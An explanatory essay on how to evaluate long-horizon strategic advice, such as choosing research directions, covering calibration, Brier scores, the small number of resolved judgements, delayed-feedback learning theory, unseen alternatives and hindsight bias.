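# Judging Strategic Advice Before Its Outcome Is Known

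## What makes a judgement slow to verify?

A researcher must decide now whether to spend the next two years on a new line of work, which she gives a 30% chance of proving valuable. She asks an adviser, who might be a senior colleague, a funder or an AI system, whether to go ahead. It will be about five years before anyone knows whether the advice was good, by which time the work will have either produced useful results or ended without them.

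Judgements like this one have *delayed verifiability*, which means people must act on them long before anyone can check them. They are common wherever commitments are large and slow, as in science funding, drug development and company strategy.

The researcher's question calls for a *strategic judgement*, a judgement about which large, slow commitment to make. The commitment here is to a *research direction*, a line of work that takes many projects and usually years, unlike a single experiment or paper. The *feedback delay* is the time between a judgement and the outcome that shows whether it was right, which is five years in her case. Forecasters call this interval the "range" of a forecast, which the pseudonymous writer niplav defines as the time from the forecast to its resolution. A *resolved judgement* is one whose outcome is known, and an adviser's track record consists of all their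 resolved judgements, including the failures.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the adviser agrees with her that the direction has a 30% chance of success, and five years later it has failed. The failure doesn't make the estimate wrong, and success wouldn't have either, because 30% allows for both outcomes. Probabilities can only be checked in groups, and a group of them can be good in two different ways.

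*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to what later succeeds than to what later fails. An adviser can have either without the other. For example, suppose three advisers each gave a probability at the start for the same ten research directions, three of which eventually prove valuable.

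| Adviser | The 3 that succeeded | The 7 that failed | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% each | 30% each | yes | no | 0.21 |
| B | 60% each | 60% for two, 0% for five | yes | yes | 0.12 |
| C | 90% each | 60% each | no | yes, perfectly | 0.255 |

Adviser A's estimate of 30% for every direction is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them succeeded. But it doesn't help our researcher choose between them, and she had already made the same estimate herself. Adviser B's estimates are just as well calibrated, since three of the five directions at 60% succeeded and none of the five at 0% did, and they would have let her rule out half the list.

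The last column holds the *Brier score*, the usual single measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so that lower is better. For adviser A:

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

C ranked every success above every failure, which is as much as anyone choosing from the list could want, but still has the worst score of the three because the estimates are far too high. Someone who knew this about C could ignore the estimates and use the ranking, but someone who took the 60% at face value would start seven projects that were going to fail.

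Statisticians split the Brier score into parts that show this. The score equals the uncertainty built into the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling the cases apart. With three successes in ten, the built-in uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A and B have no penalty. A also has no credit, so its score stays at 0.21, while B has a credit of 0.09. C has the full possible credit of 0.21, but its penalty of 0.255 more than cancels it.

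The credit is usually called resolution, which has nothing to do with a judgement being resolved. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, distinguishes resolution from discrimination. Resolution groups cases by forecast and measures whether the outcomes differed between groups, while discrimination groups them by outcome and measures whether the forecasts differed. An adviser who gives everything the same number has neither, and "discrimination" will cover both here. The site also separates the quality of a forecast from its value to someone with a decision to make. Its example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but hardly ever helps anyone decide what to do.

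Real forecasters can resemble Adviser A. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the forecasting record of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its staff attach probabilities to statements about the grants they recommend, such as whether a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. Their calibration was reasonable. Events they rated above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but that group held just eight scored predictions. Their overall Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything. This modest gain of 0.033 equals their resolution score of 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, minus a miscalibration penalty of roughly 0.004. The staff therefore judged their own uncertainty fairly well but could only weakly distinguish the events that would happen from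 those that would not.

Prieto passes on a colleague's guess that this is because calibration can come from reflecting on the limits of one's knowledge, while resolution takes research into the particular case, and most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. The guess is plausible, but nobody tested it. Another weakness in the data is that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. The record was also far from complete, even though the organisation had gone to unusual trouble to record its judgements. Of 2,850 predictions, staff had scored 743 as true or false, and 1,448, about half, had not yet come due.

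### Tactical and strategic judgement

The adviser is supposed to have a skill that researchers call research taste. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on understanding the internals of neural networks, argued in 2025 that it is mostly learned, though researchers often speak of it as a gift, and that its parts are learned at very different speeds. He separates tactical from strategic taste. Tactical judgements concern things like the design of a specific experiment, a bug in the code or the reading of a single plot, and the researcher finds out within minutes or days whether she was right. Strategic judgements concern which problem to work on or which major direction to take, and finding out takes months or years.

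Nanda compares a researcher to a neural network in training, which starts with poor settings and improves by seeing many varied examples, each with its result. He suggests that a researcher's intuition improves the same way, but that strategic questions provide very few examples. A researcher who designs one experiment a week gets about fifty results a year from which to learn experimental design. If she commits to a new direction every two years, she makes fifteen such choices in a thirty-year career. If each outcome becomes known after five years, she has seen only twelve of them when she makes her last choice.

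Nanda points out that the comparison is a little too pessimistic, because a person can learn several things from one case. A network in training often gets only a score for each example, whereas a person can examine a failed project and ask whether the idea, the execution or luck was to blame. He also thinks that good mentors can supply some of the missing examples. He bases all of this on his experience of doing and supervising research, and offers no measurements. But the central claim, that people learn faster when they find out sooner whether they were right, needs little defence. It matters to anyone seeking advice, because a brilliant experimentalist has had thousands of corrections to her experimental judgement and perhaps a handful to her sense of which research directions to pursue, yet she may well be equally confident in both.

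### Delay counted in decisions

Whether five years is a long time to wait for a verdict depends on how often the judge has to judge. A town that chooses a reservoir site once every fifty years, and learns after five whether the site was a good one, has the answer forty-five years before its next choice, so the delay does that choice no harm. An adviser who recommends a new research direction every year has nothing to learn from for the first five years, and after that each verdict concerns a judgement made several recommendations ago. If the adviser's reasoning is flawed, the flaw will affect about five more recommendations before the first sign of trouble.

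The researcher falls in between. She starts the new direction today but won't learn how it turned out until year five, so she makes her next two choices, in years two and four, without knowing the result of the first.

Machine-learning theory has an exact version of this point. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a forecaster who must keep choosing before the results of earlier choices arrive, such as a website that has to show the next visitor an advertisement before it has registered whether the last visitor clicked. The paper measures performance by *regret*, the gap between what the forecaster earned and what the best single fixed strategy would have earned over the same period. Its bounds on regret depend on how many results are still outstanding when the next choice is due, and calendar time affects them only by changing that number.

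The method behind the result is simple. If at most G results are ever outstanding, run G + 1 copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes one choice, then sits idle until the result of that choice comes in, and meanwhile the other copies take their turns. No copy ever experiences a delay. The price is that each sees only a fraction of the cases. If an ordinary learner's regret after n choices is at most f(n), the regret of the whole arrangement is at most

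(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For many learning problems, f grows like the square root of n, and the delay then multiplies the bound by √(G + 1). The reservoir planners have no results outstanding when they choose again, so their factor is 1. The researcher has two outstanding, so the factor is √3, about 1.7. The yearly adviser has five (counting the one about to arrive), so the factor is √6, about 2.4.

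These factors are upper limits for a well-designed algorithm over a long run of similar choices. They don't predict how human advisers will perform, because nobody's career is such a run, but the way regret grows with delay does carry over. Joulani and colleagues also found that this growth depends on how stable the conditions are. Delay multiplies the regret in the hardest setting, where outcomes may follow any pattern. When every outcome comes from the same unchanging odds, delay instead adds a fixed amount of regret, which matters less as the number of choices grows.

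Measuring delay in decisions rather than years raises two complications. First, an adviser and the person advised can wait the same five years but face quite different delays. A funder who advises fifty researchers a year has about 250 recommendations awaiting outcomes at any time, but from the sixth year on also learns fifty outcomes a year, which no single researcher ever will. Second, the reservoir planners are not hurt by delay, but they are still poorly placed to learn because they see only one outcome in fifty years. Faster feedback would not solve this, because they make so few decisions.

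### Four conditions that often accompany delay

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that experience teaches people to decide rationally only under certain conditions, above all accurate and immediate feedback, and that managers, entrepreneurs and politicians often lack these conditions. They were replying to economists, who have sometimes defended the assumption that people decide rationally by saying that experience will teach them to. Delay was only one of the obstacles they listed. Four other conditions accompany it so often that people tend to blame the delay for them too. To separate delay from the other four, a reader can imagine that the five years shrank to a single day and see which problems remain.

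Even if results came in immediately, chance would still make a judgement hard to verify, because a sound choice can fail and a foolish one can succeed. The *unobserved alternatives* would also remain a problem, since the researcher would learn how her chosen direction turned out but not how the one she gave up would have done. This problem is especially severe for an adviser. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models an adviser who repeatedly makes recommendations to someone who makes his own choices, so the results of the advice are seen only when the two agree.

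Unclear criteria of success would still be a problem if the result arrived at once, because people might not agree on what it showed. The researcher wants her direction to "prove valuable", which might mean that others cite it, that others build on it, or that it turns out to be true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had this problem when he tried to score old forecasts made for ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague for anyone to say whether they had come true, even though their dates had passed.

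*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses plans to hand AI safety research over to AI systems, sorts research tasks from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a result that experts can verify and agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but it may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell at a glance whether a photograph has a bus in it. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is one that lacks clear criteria and whose results humans also judge in systematically flawed ways. The paper includes steering a body of research in this category, including deciding whether a given direction is worth pursuing.

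Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Their criticism of the physicists is rather harsh, since every other wave known at the time needed a medium. But the example does show that Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 settled the question, and that without such work another fifty years would have changed little.

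The last condition is a changing world. This differs from delay because even a prompt and correct verdict can describe circumstances that no longer hold. Hogarth et al. (2015) point out that people learn from experience in one setting and act on it in another, so the lesson is only as good as the match between the two. Delay does make this problem worse, since a field can change a lot in five years. The researcher may discover in year five that her direction was an excellent choice for the tools and rivals that existed when she started, but by then she needs to know what to do with the current ones.

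Delay can also occur without the other four difficulties. An astronomer who computes the time of an eclipse in 2090 will not live to see it checked, but chance hardly affects the result, everybody agrees on what would count as an error, the check doesn't depend on what a rejected option would have led to, and the orbits will behave as they do now. The researcher's adviser faces the delay and all four of the other difficulties.

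## Why does the outcome come too late to correct the judgement?

When the researcher learns in year five that her direction has failed, it is too late to change her decision to pursue it. Her two-year commitment ended three years earlier. If she had known the outcome after six months, she could have saved the remaining eighteen months.

Even fast feedback often comes too late for the decision it tests. Someone who left the umbrella at home on a weather forecaster's advice is already wet when the rain proves the advice wrong. But the forecaster makes another forecast the next day, and after a year has hundreds of results to use in improving later ones. Feedback on research directions usually comes too late to improve later decisions as well. When the researcher asks her question, the outcomes of so few of the adviser's earlier judgements are known that neither of them can tell how good the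 adviser is at judging research directions.

### The number of resolved judgements

If an adviser makes r strategic judgements a year and each takes D years to resolve, everything from the last D years is still open. After T years, the number of resolved judgements is therefore

r × (T − D)

Suppose the researcher's adviser makes four such judgements a year, for her and for others. With a five-year delay, the adviser sees no results until year five, and after ten years has results for only 20 of 40 judgements. That pace is normal in research. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, also counts only a few pieces of feedback on taste a year.

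Chance has a large effect on a record of 20 directions. If the adviser gave each one a 70% chance of success and is perfectly calibrated, the expected number of successes is 14, but the probability that the actual number falls between 10 and 18 is more than 97%. No result in that range would be a good reason to doubt the 70%. Such a result could also come from a badly calibrated adviser. If the "70%" directions really succeeded only half the time, the number of successes would still fall between 10 and 18 with a probability of about 59%.

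Organisations that score their predictions face the same shortage. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published a chart of its 198 resolved forecasts in ten groups by stated probability, or about 20 per group. Open Philanthropy had more, with at least 40 scored predictions in every group except the highest in the record that Prieto describes. Even so, if 28 out of 40 predictions come true, his method gives a 90% interval for the real rate from a little under 60% to about 80%. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about outcomes four or more years away, so the record mostly covers questions that resolve sooner than the researcher's.

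The formula also optimistically assumes that every judgement gets a verdict when it comes due. Of the 1,345 Open Philanthropy predictions that were ready to be scored, staff had marked only 55% as true or false. They had looked at another 115 without reaching a verdict and had not yet got to the rest, many of which were waiting for a grant to come up for renewal. At that rate, only 11 of the adviser's 20 cases would get a verdict. Muehlhauser found that the information needed to check old long-range forecasts could also be hard to get, even when their wording was precise.

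Good and bad news may also take different amounts of time to arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) deals with computer programs that classify a stream of cases and learn the right answers late, as when a bank confirms a fraud only after a dispute. If an answer's delay, or whether it arrives at all, depends on the prediction or on the answer itself, the record so far can be biased. Otherwise, the record is only out of date.

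Research directions may well fail visibly sooner than they succeed. Suppose failures become obvious after two years, while successes take the full five. After ten years, the perfectly calibrated adviser has made 32 recommendations that are at least two years old, and about 10 of them have visibly failed. Of the 20 that are at least five years old, 14 have visibly succeeded. The record then shows 14 successes in 24 cases, or 58%, and the adviser looks overconfident. Ignoring every recommendation less than five years old, including those that have already failed, avoids this error but reduces the count back to 20.

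### The size of an informative record

The number of cases a researcher needs depends on how large a flaw she wants to detect. Suppose she wants to accept an adviser whose plans succeed 70% of the time when he gives them a 70% chance, and reject one whose plans succeed only 60% of the time when he says the same. She sets a pass mark for the share of successes in the record. She then needs enough cases that the 60% adviser would pass by luck only 5% of the time, while the 70% adviser would pass 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

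With n cases and a true rate of p, the observed share of successes varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In a normal distribution, 5% of the results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The pass mark has to satisfy both requirements:

0.6 + 1.645 × √(0.24/n) = 0.7 − 0.842 × √(0.21/n)

Solving for n gives

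√n = (1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.1 ≈ 11.9

so she needs about 142 cases, and the adviser passes with 95 successes or more. (Presuming the adviser reliable and looking for evidence of 60% takes almost as many, 136.)

A forecaster who makes one forecast a day and learns the result the next day collects 142 cases in under five months. The adviser needs 35.5 years to make 142 recommendations and another five to learn the result of the last one, about 40 years in all.

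The delay accounts for only five of those 40 years. Even if every result arrived overnight, the test would still take 35 years because the adviser so seldom makes such a judgement. In a stable world, the small number of cases is a far bigger obstacle than slow feedback.

Larger flaws show up sooner. If the adviser's "70%" really meant 50%, 37 cases would be enough to detect the error, which takes about 14 years. If it meant 65%, the researcher would need nearly 550. These numbers also assume that the recommendations succeed or fail independently. Ten directions that all rely on the same new instrument may all fail because the instrument doesn't work, and she would then learn little more from them than from one case.

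### Evidence that loses its relevance

So far, a result from 30 years ago has counted as much as one from last month. In a field whose tools and open problems change, the older result should count for less. A simple model can only illustrate how much this matters, because nobody has measured how fast experience of research directions goes out of date.

Say that a case loses half its relevance every h years, starting from the day of the judgement. A case that is a years old then counts as 2^(−a/h) of a fresh one. The adviser adds r cases a year but can use only those older than D. Adding up the weights of all the usable cases, back into the indefinite past, gives

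∫ r × 2^(−a/h) da, from a = D to ∞ = r × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−D/h)

This is the most an adviser can accumulate, however long the career. If relevance halves every two and a half years, the limit is 4 × 3.61 × ¼, or about 3.6 fresh cases. Without the delay, which accounts for the ¼, it would be 14.4. After ten years the adviser has the equivalent of 2.7 fresh cases, and another 30 years add less than one.

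| Relevance halves every | Ceiling without delay | Ceiling with a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 14.4 cases | 3.6 cases |
| 5 years | 28.9 cases | 14.4 cases |
| 10 years | 57.7 cases | 40.8 cases |
| 20 years | 115 cases | 97 cases |

All of these ceilings are below the 142 cases that the researcher's test requires. A ceiling of 142 would require relevance to take at least about 28 years to halve.

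Delay by itself now lowers the ceiling, multiplying it by 2^(−D/h), where D is the delay and h is the half-life. A five-year delay removes three quarters of the evidence in the fastest-changing field in the table and about a sixth in the slowest.

Computer scientists who test learning programs on changing data use a similar ratio. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay before the right answer arrives by the time the old conditions take to give way to new ones. It classes a ratio of 0.25 as safe and a ratio of 2 as unsafe, because at 2 the conditions behind a prediction have completely disappeared before the answer arrives. The adviser in the first row of the table also has a ratio of 2, but that ratio is based on a half-life, so a quarter of the relevance remains when the outcome is known.

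There is some evidence that such delays hurt the performance of real learning programs. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Parreira and Prati compared seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew.

Delay also makes it harder to notice when conditions change. According to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), most methods for detecting change monitor whether a program's predictions are right. In an experiment with 100,000 cases, when the answers arrived immediately, most of the alarms came right after the changes. An adviser who relied on results alone would notice new conditions only when the first recommendation made under them resolved, five years later. Human advisers can also notice change in other ways, such as reading about a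 new instrument long before any project that uses it succeeds or fails.

A single half-life also can't describe every kind of lesson. If an adviser learns from old cases that she always underestimates how long projects take, she can probably still use that lesson after the tools have changed, but what she learned about which tools to choose may suddenly become worthless.

### Online learning with delayed feedback

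Researchers in online learning theory work out how much late results add to a learner's regret, the shortfall against the best fixed strategy. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits regret into a part that the learner would have incurred even without the delay and a part that the delay causes.

Joulani and colleagues found that delay does a fixed amount of harm when the odds don't change, because the order of the results then makes no difference. If a kind of direction succeeds 30% of the time, a result from five years ago is as informative as one from today. Their algorithm stores the results for each option in a queue and trains an ordinary learner on them. When the learner picks an option whose queue is empty, the algorithm keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result arrives.

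The extra regret caused by the delay is at most the sum of one product per option: how much worse the option is than the best one, multiplied by the largest number of its results ever outstanding. Suppose the adviser has to learn which of two kinds of direction is better, when one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 30%. With four recommendations a year and a five-year delay, at most 20 results are outstanding at once. The delay therefore leads to at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 fewer successes on average over a whole career, however long it is.

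In the hardest setting, delay multiplies the regret because conditions can stay the same for just as long as results take to arrive, then change. An adviser with 20 results outstanding would make 21 recommendations under each set of conditions before any result could improve them, and so would make the same mistake 21 times. The square-root factor in the regret bound is then √21, or about 4.6.

Joulani and colleagues could show that this multiplication is unavoidable only for a learner who finds out afterwards how every option would have done. The adviser sees only the results of the options people chose, a situation that theorists call a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) recounts how later work settled it. After n choices among K options, with a delay of d choices, the worst-case regret is at least of the order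 of the larger of

√(Kn) and √(dn log K)

*An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) gives a method that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. This result improves on earlier bounds, in which the delay multiplied the loss from having many options, but the loss from delay still grows with the number of choices.

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) adapts an earlier method so that it does nearly as well as possible whether or not the odds are stable. Delay adds a fixed amount to the algorithm's losses if the odds are stable and a growing amount if they are not. The algorithm doesn't need to be told in advance which case applies, but no method can keep the added loss fixed when the odds are unstable.

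These theorems rest on assumptions that research advice may not meet. Joulani and colleagues' result that delay adds only a fixed amount of regret holds only if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, and that is false when failures show sooner than successes. Regret also compares the learner with a strategy that never changes, which is a weak standard in a changing world. An adviser could match the best fixed strategy of the last 30 years and still give poor advice in most of those years.

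Other researchers have therefore compared the learner with a best choice that moves. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, found that the regret then grows as

√(dn(P + 1))

where P is the total distance the best choice moves over the n rounds, and they proved that no method can do better in the worst case. Delay and change multiply each other under the root. If the delay becomes four times as long and P + 1 four times as large, the bound becomes four times as large, whereas either alone would only double it.

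Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, proved that a learner who relies on final results alone can be forced to bear the losses caused by the delay again after every abrupt change. If the time between changes is no longer than the delay, each result is obsolete when it arrives and learning is impossible. The adviser would face this in a field that changed completely every five years. If the field changed every ten years, the adviser would make half of all recommendations before seeing any result from the current conditions.

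They also ran simulations with 8,000 choices and three changes. When the delay was long, standard algorithms kept losing at a steady rate. So did an algorithm that the experimenters told exactly when each change happened, because it still had to wait for results from the new conditions. Their own algorithm did much better by using signals that arrive early. But Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Delayed Bandits* that such signals don't help if their relation to the final outcome can vary arbitrarily.

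A learner can therefore benefit from a stable period only if it lasts longer than the delay, d. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) gives a regret bound that applies to any stretch of rounds taken separately, and the same condition follows from it. If the best choice stays the same for L rounds, the main part of the regret grows as √(L + Ld). Leaving constants aside, this is smaller than L only if L is greater than d + 1. On shorter stretches, the bound does not rule out the learner being wrong in every round.

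### The objection that delay only postpones learning

When an outcome takes five years to arrive, the adviser starts learning later and may not learn the same lessons as they would have from a prompt result.

This is right in a stable world with many cases. A funding agency that rates 300 proposals a year would have its 142 resolved cases after about five and a half years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the first results. After that, results would come in as fast as new proposals. If the odds stayed the same, the agency would go through that wait only once and could apply what it learned to thousands of decisions.

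Learning to be calibrated doesn't even require stable odds, provided there are enough cases. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who estimates each patient's chance of having a disease and finds out only at a follow-up visit, after an interval that differs from patient to patient. The paper studies *multicalibration*, which is calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. It shows that the total error after n predictions can be kept to the order of

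√(n + total delay)

whatever pattern the outcomes follow. With a constant delay, the average error per prediction therefore shrinks towards zero. The delay still has a price. If each outcome arrives 20 predictions late, the guarantee requires about ten times as many cases to reach the same average error. A busy clinic could collect them in weeks.

An adviser with four cases a year ends a 30-year career with 100 resolved judgements, too few for the researcher to tell 70% from 60% with the confidence she wanted. If the field also changes, most of those cases will concern conditions that no longer exist, and waiting longer won't increase the number that are still relevant.

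Delayed feedback does harm even in a stable world, because the adviser makes 20 recommendations before learning how the first one turned out. If a correctable flaw lowers their success rate from 70% to 60%, those 20 recommendations produce two fewer successes on average, and the people who asked first bear the loss. The objection also depends on the same adviser still being there to learn from the outcomes. People retire or change fields, and developers may replace an AI model before the outcome of any of its strategic advice is known.

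## What does a late outcome reveal about the advice?

Suppose the researcher followed the advice, and after five years she knows how the direction turned out. She will be inclined to trust the adviser next time if it succeeded, and to ask someone else if it failed. Either reaction can easily go too far, because one outcome is weak evidence about the adviser.

### One success or one failure

Suppose 30% of a good adviser's picks succeed and 10% of a poor adviser's. The researcher doesn't know which kind she has, so she starts with a 50% probability that the adviser is good. To update it, she needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A success is three times as probable with a good adviser (0.3/0.1), so even odds become 3 to 1, and the probability that the adviser is good rises to 75%. For a failure, the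 ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so the odds become 0.78 to 1 and the probability falls to 44%.

A failure changes so little because most directions fail, whoever recommends them. Each further failure multiplies the odds by 7/9 again, and it takes nine in a row to bring the probability below 10%:

(7/9)⁹ ≈ 0.104, and 0.104 / 1.104 ≈ 9.4%

After eight failures it is still about 12%. At four recommendations a year, the ninth outcome arrives seven years after the first recommendation.

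A success is better evidence, but even good advisers seldom produce one. After a good adviser's first outcome, the researcher's confidence that the adviser is good will be 75% three times in ten and 44% the other seven, an average of only 53%. The 75% also depends on poor advisers' picks rarely succeeding. If 20% of them succeeded, one success would raise her confidence to only 60%.

Good advice can fail more often than it succeeds. A 30% chance of a result worth ten times the resources spent on it is an excellent bet, but it fails 70% of the time. If the researcher dropped every adviser whose first recommendation failed, she would drop 70% of the good ones along with 90% of the poor ones.

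### Direction and execution

A project can fail because the direction was unsound or because the team did the work badly, and only the first is the adviser's fault. Suppose a sound direction succeeds half the time and an unsound one never does. If 60% of the good adviser's picks are sound and 20% of the poor adviser's are, their success rates are 30% and 10%, as before. But the researcher can now learn more from a failure if she can find out what caused it.

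| What she learns | Chance with a good adviser | Chance with a poor adviser | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project succeeded | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| It failed, but the direction was sound | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| It failed because the direction was unsound | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| It failed, cause unknown | 70% | 90% | 44% |

If the team carried out a sound direction badly, she should trust the adviser as much as if the project had succeeded, because the adviser did their job, which was to find a sound direction.

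In practice, the cause of an outcome is often hard to establish. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes the same problem in emergency medicine. Physicians see what happens immediately after a treatment but often don't see the long-term result. Even if they did, it would be ambiguous, because later treatment and the patient's own behaviour also affect it. Five years of research leave at least as much room for other influences. The adviser and the team are best placed to explain a failure, but the adviser would rather blame the team, and the team would rather blame the direction it was given.

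Successes can mislead in the same way. The table assumes nobody can rescue an unsound direction, but a very good team might notice the problem in the first year and turn the project into something else that works. The adviser would then get credit for a direction the team had abandoned.

### Options that nobody tried

The researcher never sees how the direction she gave up would have turned out. Judging the adviser by many recommendations leaves the same gap in the evidence, because most of the directions the adviser advised against never go ahead.

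In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth ask why people stay confident in judgements that are not very accurate. Larrick and Feiler cite their work when discussing a manager who hires staff. The manager learns how the people she hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed, so she can't tell whether the qualities she looks for predict success.

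A table with invented numbers illustrates the problem. In each of three fields, an adviser considers 100 directions and recommends 20, of which 6 succeed.

| Field | Recommended directions that succeed | Rejected directions that would have succeeded | Success rate of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10% |
| Y | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 30% |
| Z | 6 of 20 (30%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 50% |

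We see outcomes only for the directions the advisers recommended, so all three have identical track records. But the adviser in field X does three times as well as random choice, the one in field Y does no better than chance, and the one in field Z does so badly that people should consider doing the opposite. The earlier comparison between a 30% adviser and a 10% adviser only makes sense if both choose from equally promising options.

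People don't readily correct for outcomes they can't see. Larrick and Feiler describe a shop manager who has to estimate demand from past sales. When the goods sell out, she knows demand was greater than her stock, but not by how much. In experiments with this problem, people came to underestimate demand, even with training in the basic principles and a financial incentive to get it right.

A large funder could get some of the missing evidence by supporting a few rejected directions, chosen at random. Without random selection, the evidence is harder to interpret, because some rejected directions go ahead only when their supporters are unusually determined or find money elsewhere, and these may not resemble the ones that nobody pursued. The researcher can't run such a lottery, because each direction takes two years of her career.

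### Advice that brings about its own success

Even if we could see how every rejected direction turned out, we might still not know how skilled the adviser was. A respected adviser's recommendation may attract money and talented people to a direction, which makes it more likely to succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth called such influences treatment effects, and showed that they can make a judge's choices look accurate even when the judgement behind them predicts very little.

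Suppose, for example, that the adviser in Field X has no skill and picks the 20 recommendations at random. Every direction has a 5% chance of success on its own, but a recommendation brings enough support to raise the chance to 30%. On average, 6 of the 20 recommended directions and 4 of the 80 rejected ones would succeed, as in the table. An accurate record of all 100 outcomes would not distinguish this adviser from one with excellent judgement.

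To tell whether recommended directions succeeded because the advice was good or because they received support, a funder would have to break the link between recommendation and support, for instance by giving some rejected directions the same money and staff. If these succeeded about as often as the recommended ones, the success came from the support.

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants from the adviser. If the adviser's approval brings in funding, following the advice may be sensible even if the adviser can't tell a good direction from a bad one. But the researcher shouldn't rely on such an adviser for a private opinion that brings no funding.

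Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. If fifty researchers hear that a direction is promising and all pursue it, most may find that someone else has published first. The adviser was right about the direction, but the advice still turned out badly for most of them.

### Hindsight bias

The calculations so far assume that people read the outcome correctly. But people who review old advice usually know how things turned out, and that knowledge changes their view of what anyone could have known at the time. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

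*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so the sentence was false for three of them.

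English-speaking students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. In all 24 such comparisons across the accounts, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

This isn't necessarily an error, because an outcome can teach people something about how such events go. Fischhoff therefore told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average. When he asked another group to guess what students who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, the difference was still 8.7 points.

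The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Someone investigating why a research project failed may make the same mistake. A remark in an old plan about an unreliable supplier looks like a warning once the supplier has failed to deliver.

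In Fischhoff's data, learning that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds. If that applied to the researcher's direction, a reasonable estimate of 30% would look too low after a success, because people would think the chance had been about 46%. After a failure, they would think it had been about 18%, and the adviser would seem too optimistic. The factor of two is an average, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

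Later studies mostly support the finding, though the size of the effect varies. Researchers usually express it as *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, a fairly small effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35.

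Replications of the original work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists their attempt as successful, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave a d of 0.12. The catalogue also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is so similar to Seda's study that it may describe the same one.

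One or two failures don't outweigh the many studies that found the bias, but they are a reason to doubt that it is equally strong everywhere. The most relevant replication for judging research advice is another by Chen and colleagues, who repeated an experiment on how people judge the results of scientific studies. They found hindsight bias there too, with 608 participants and a d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

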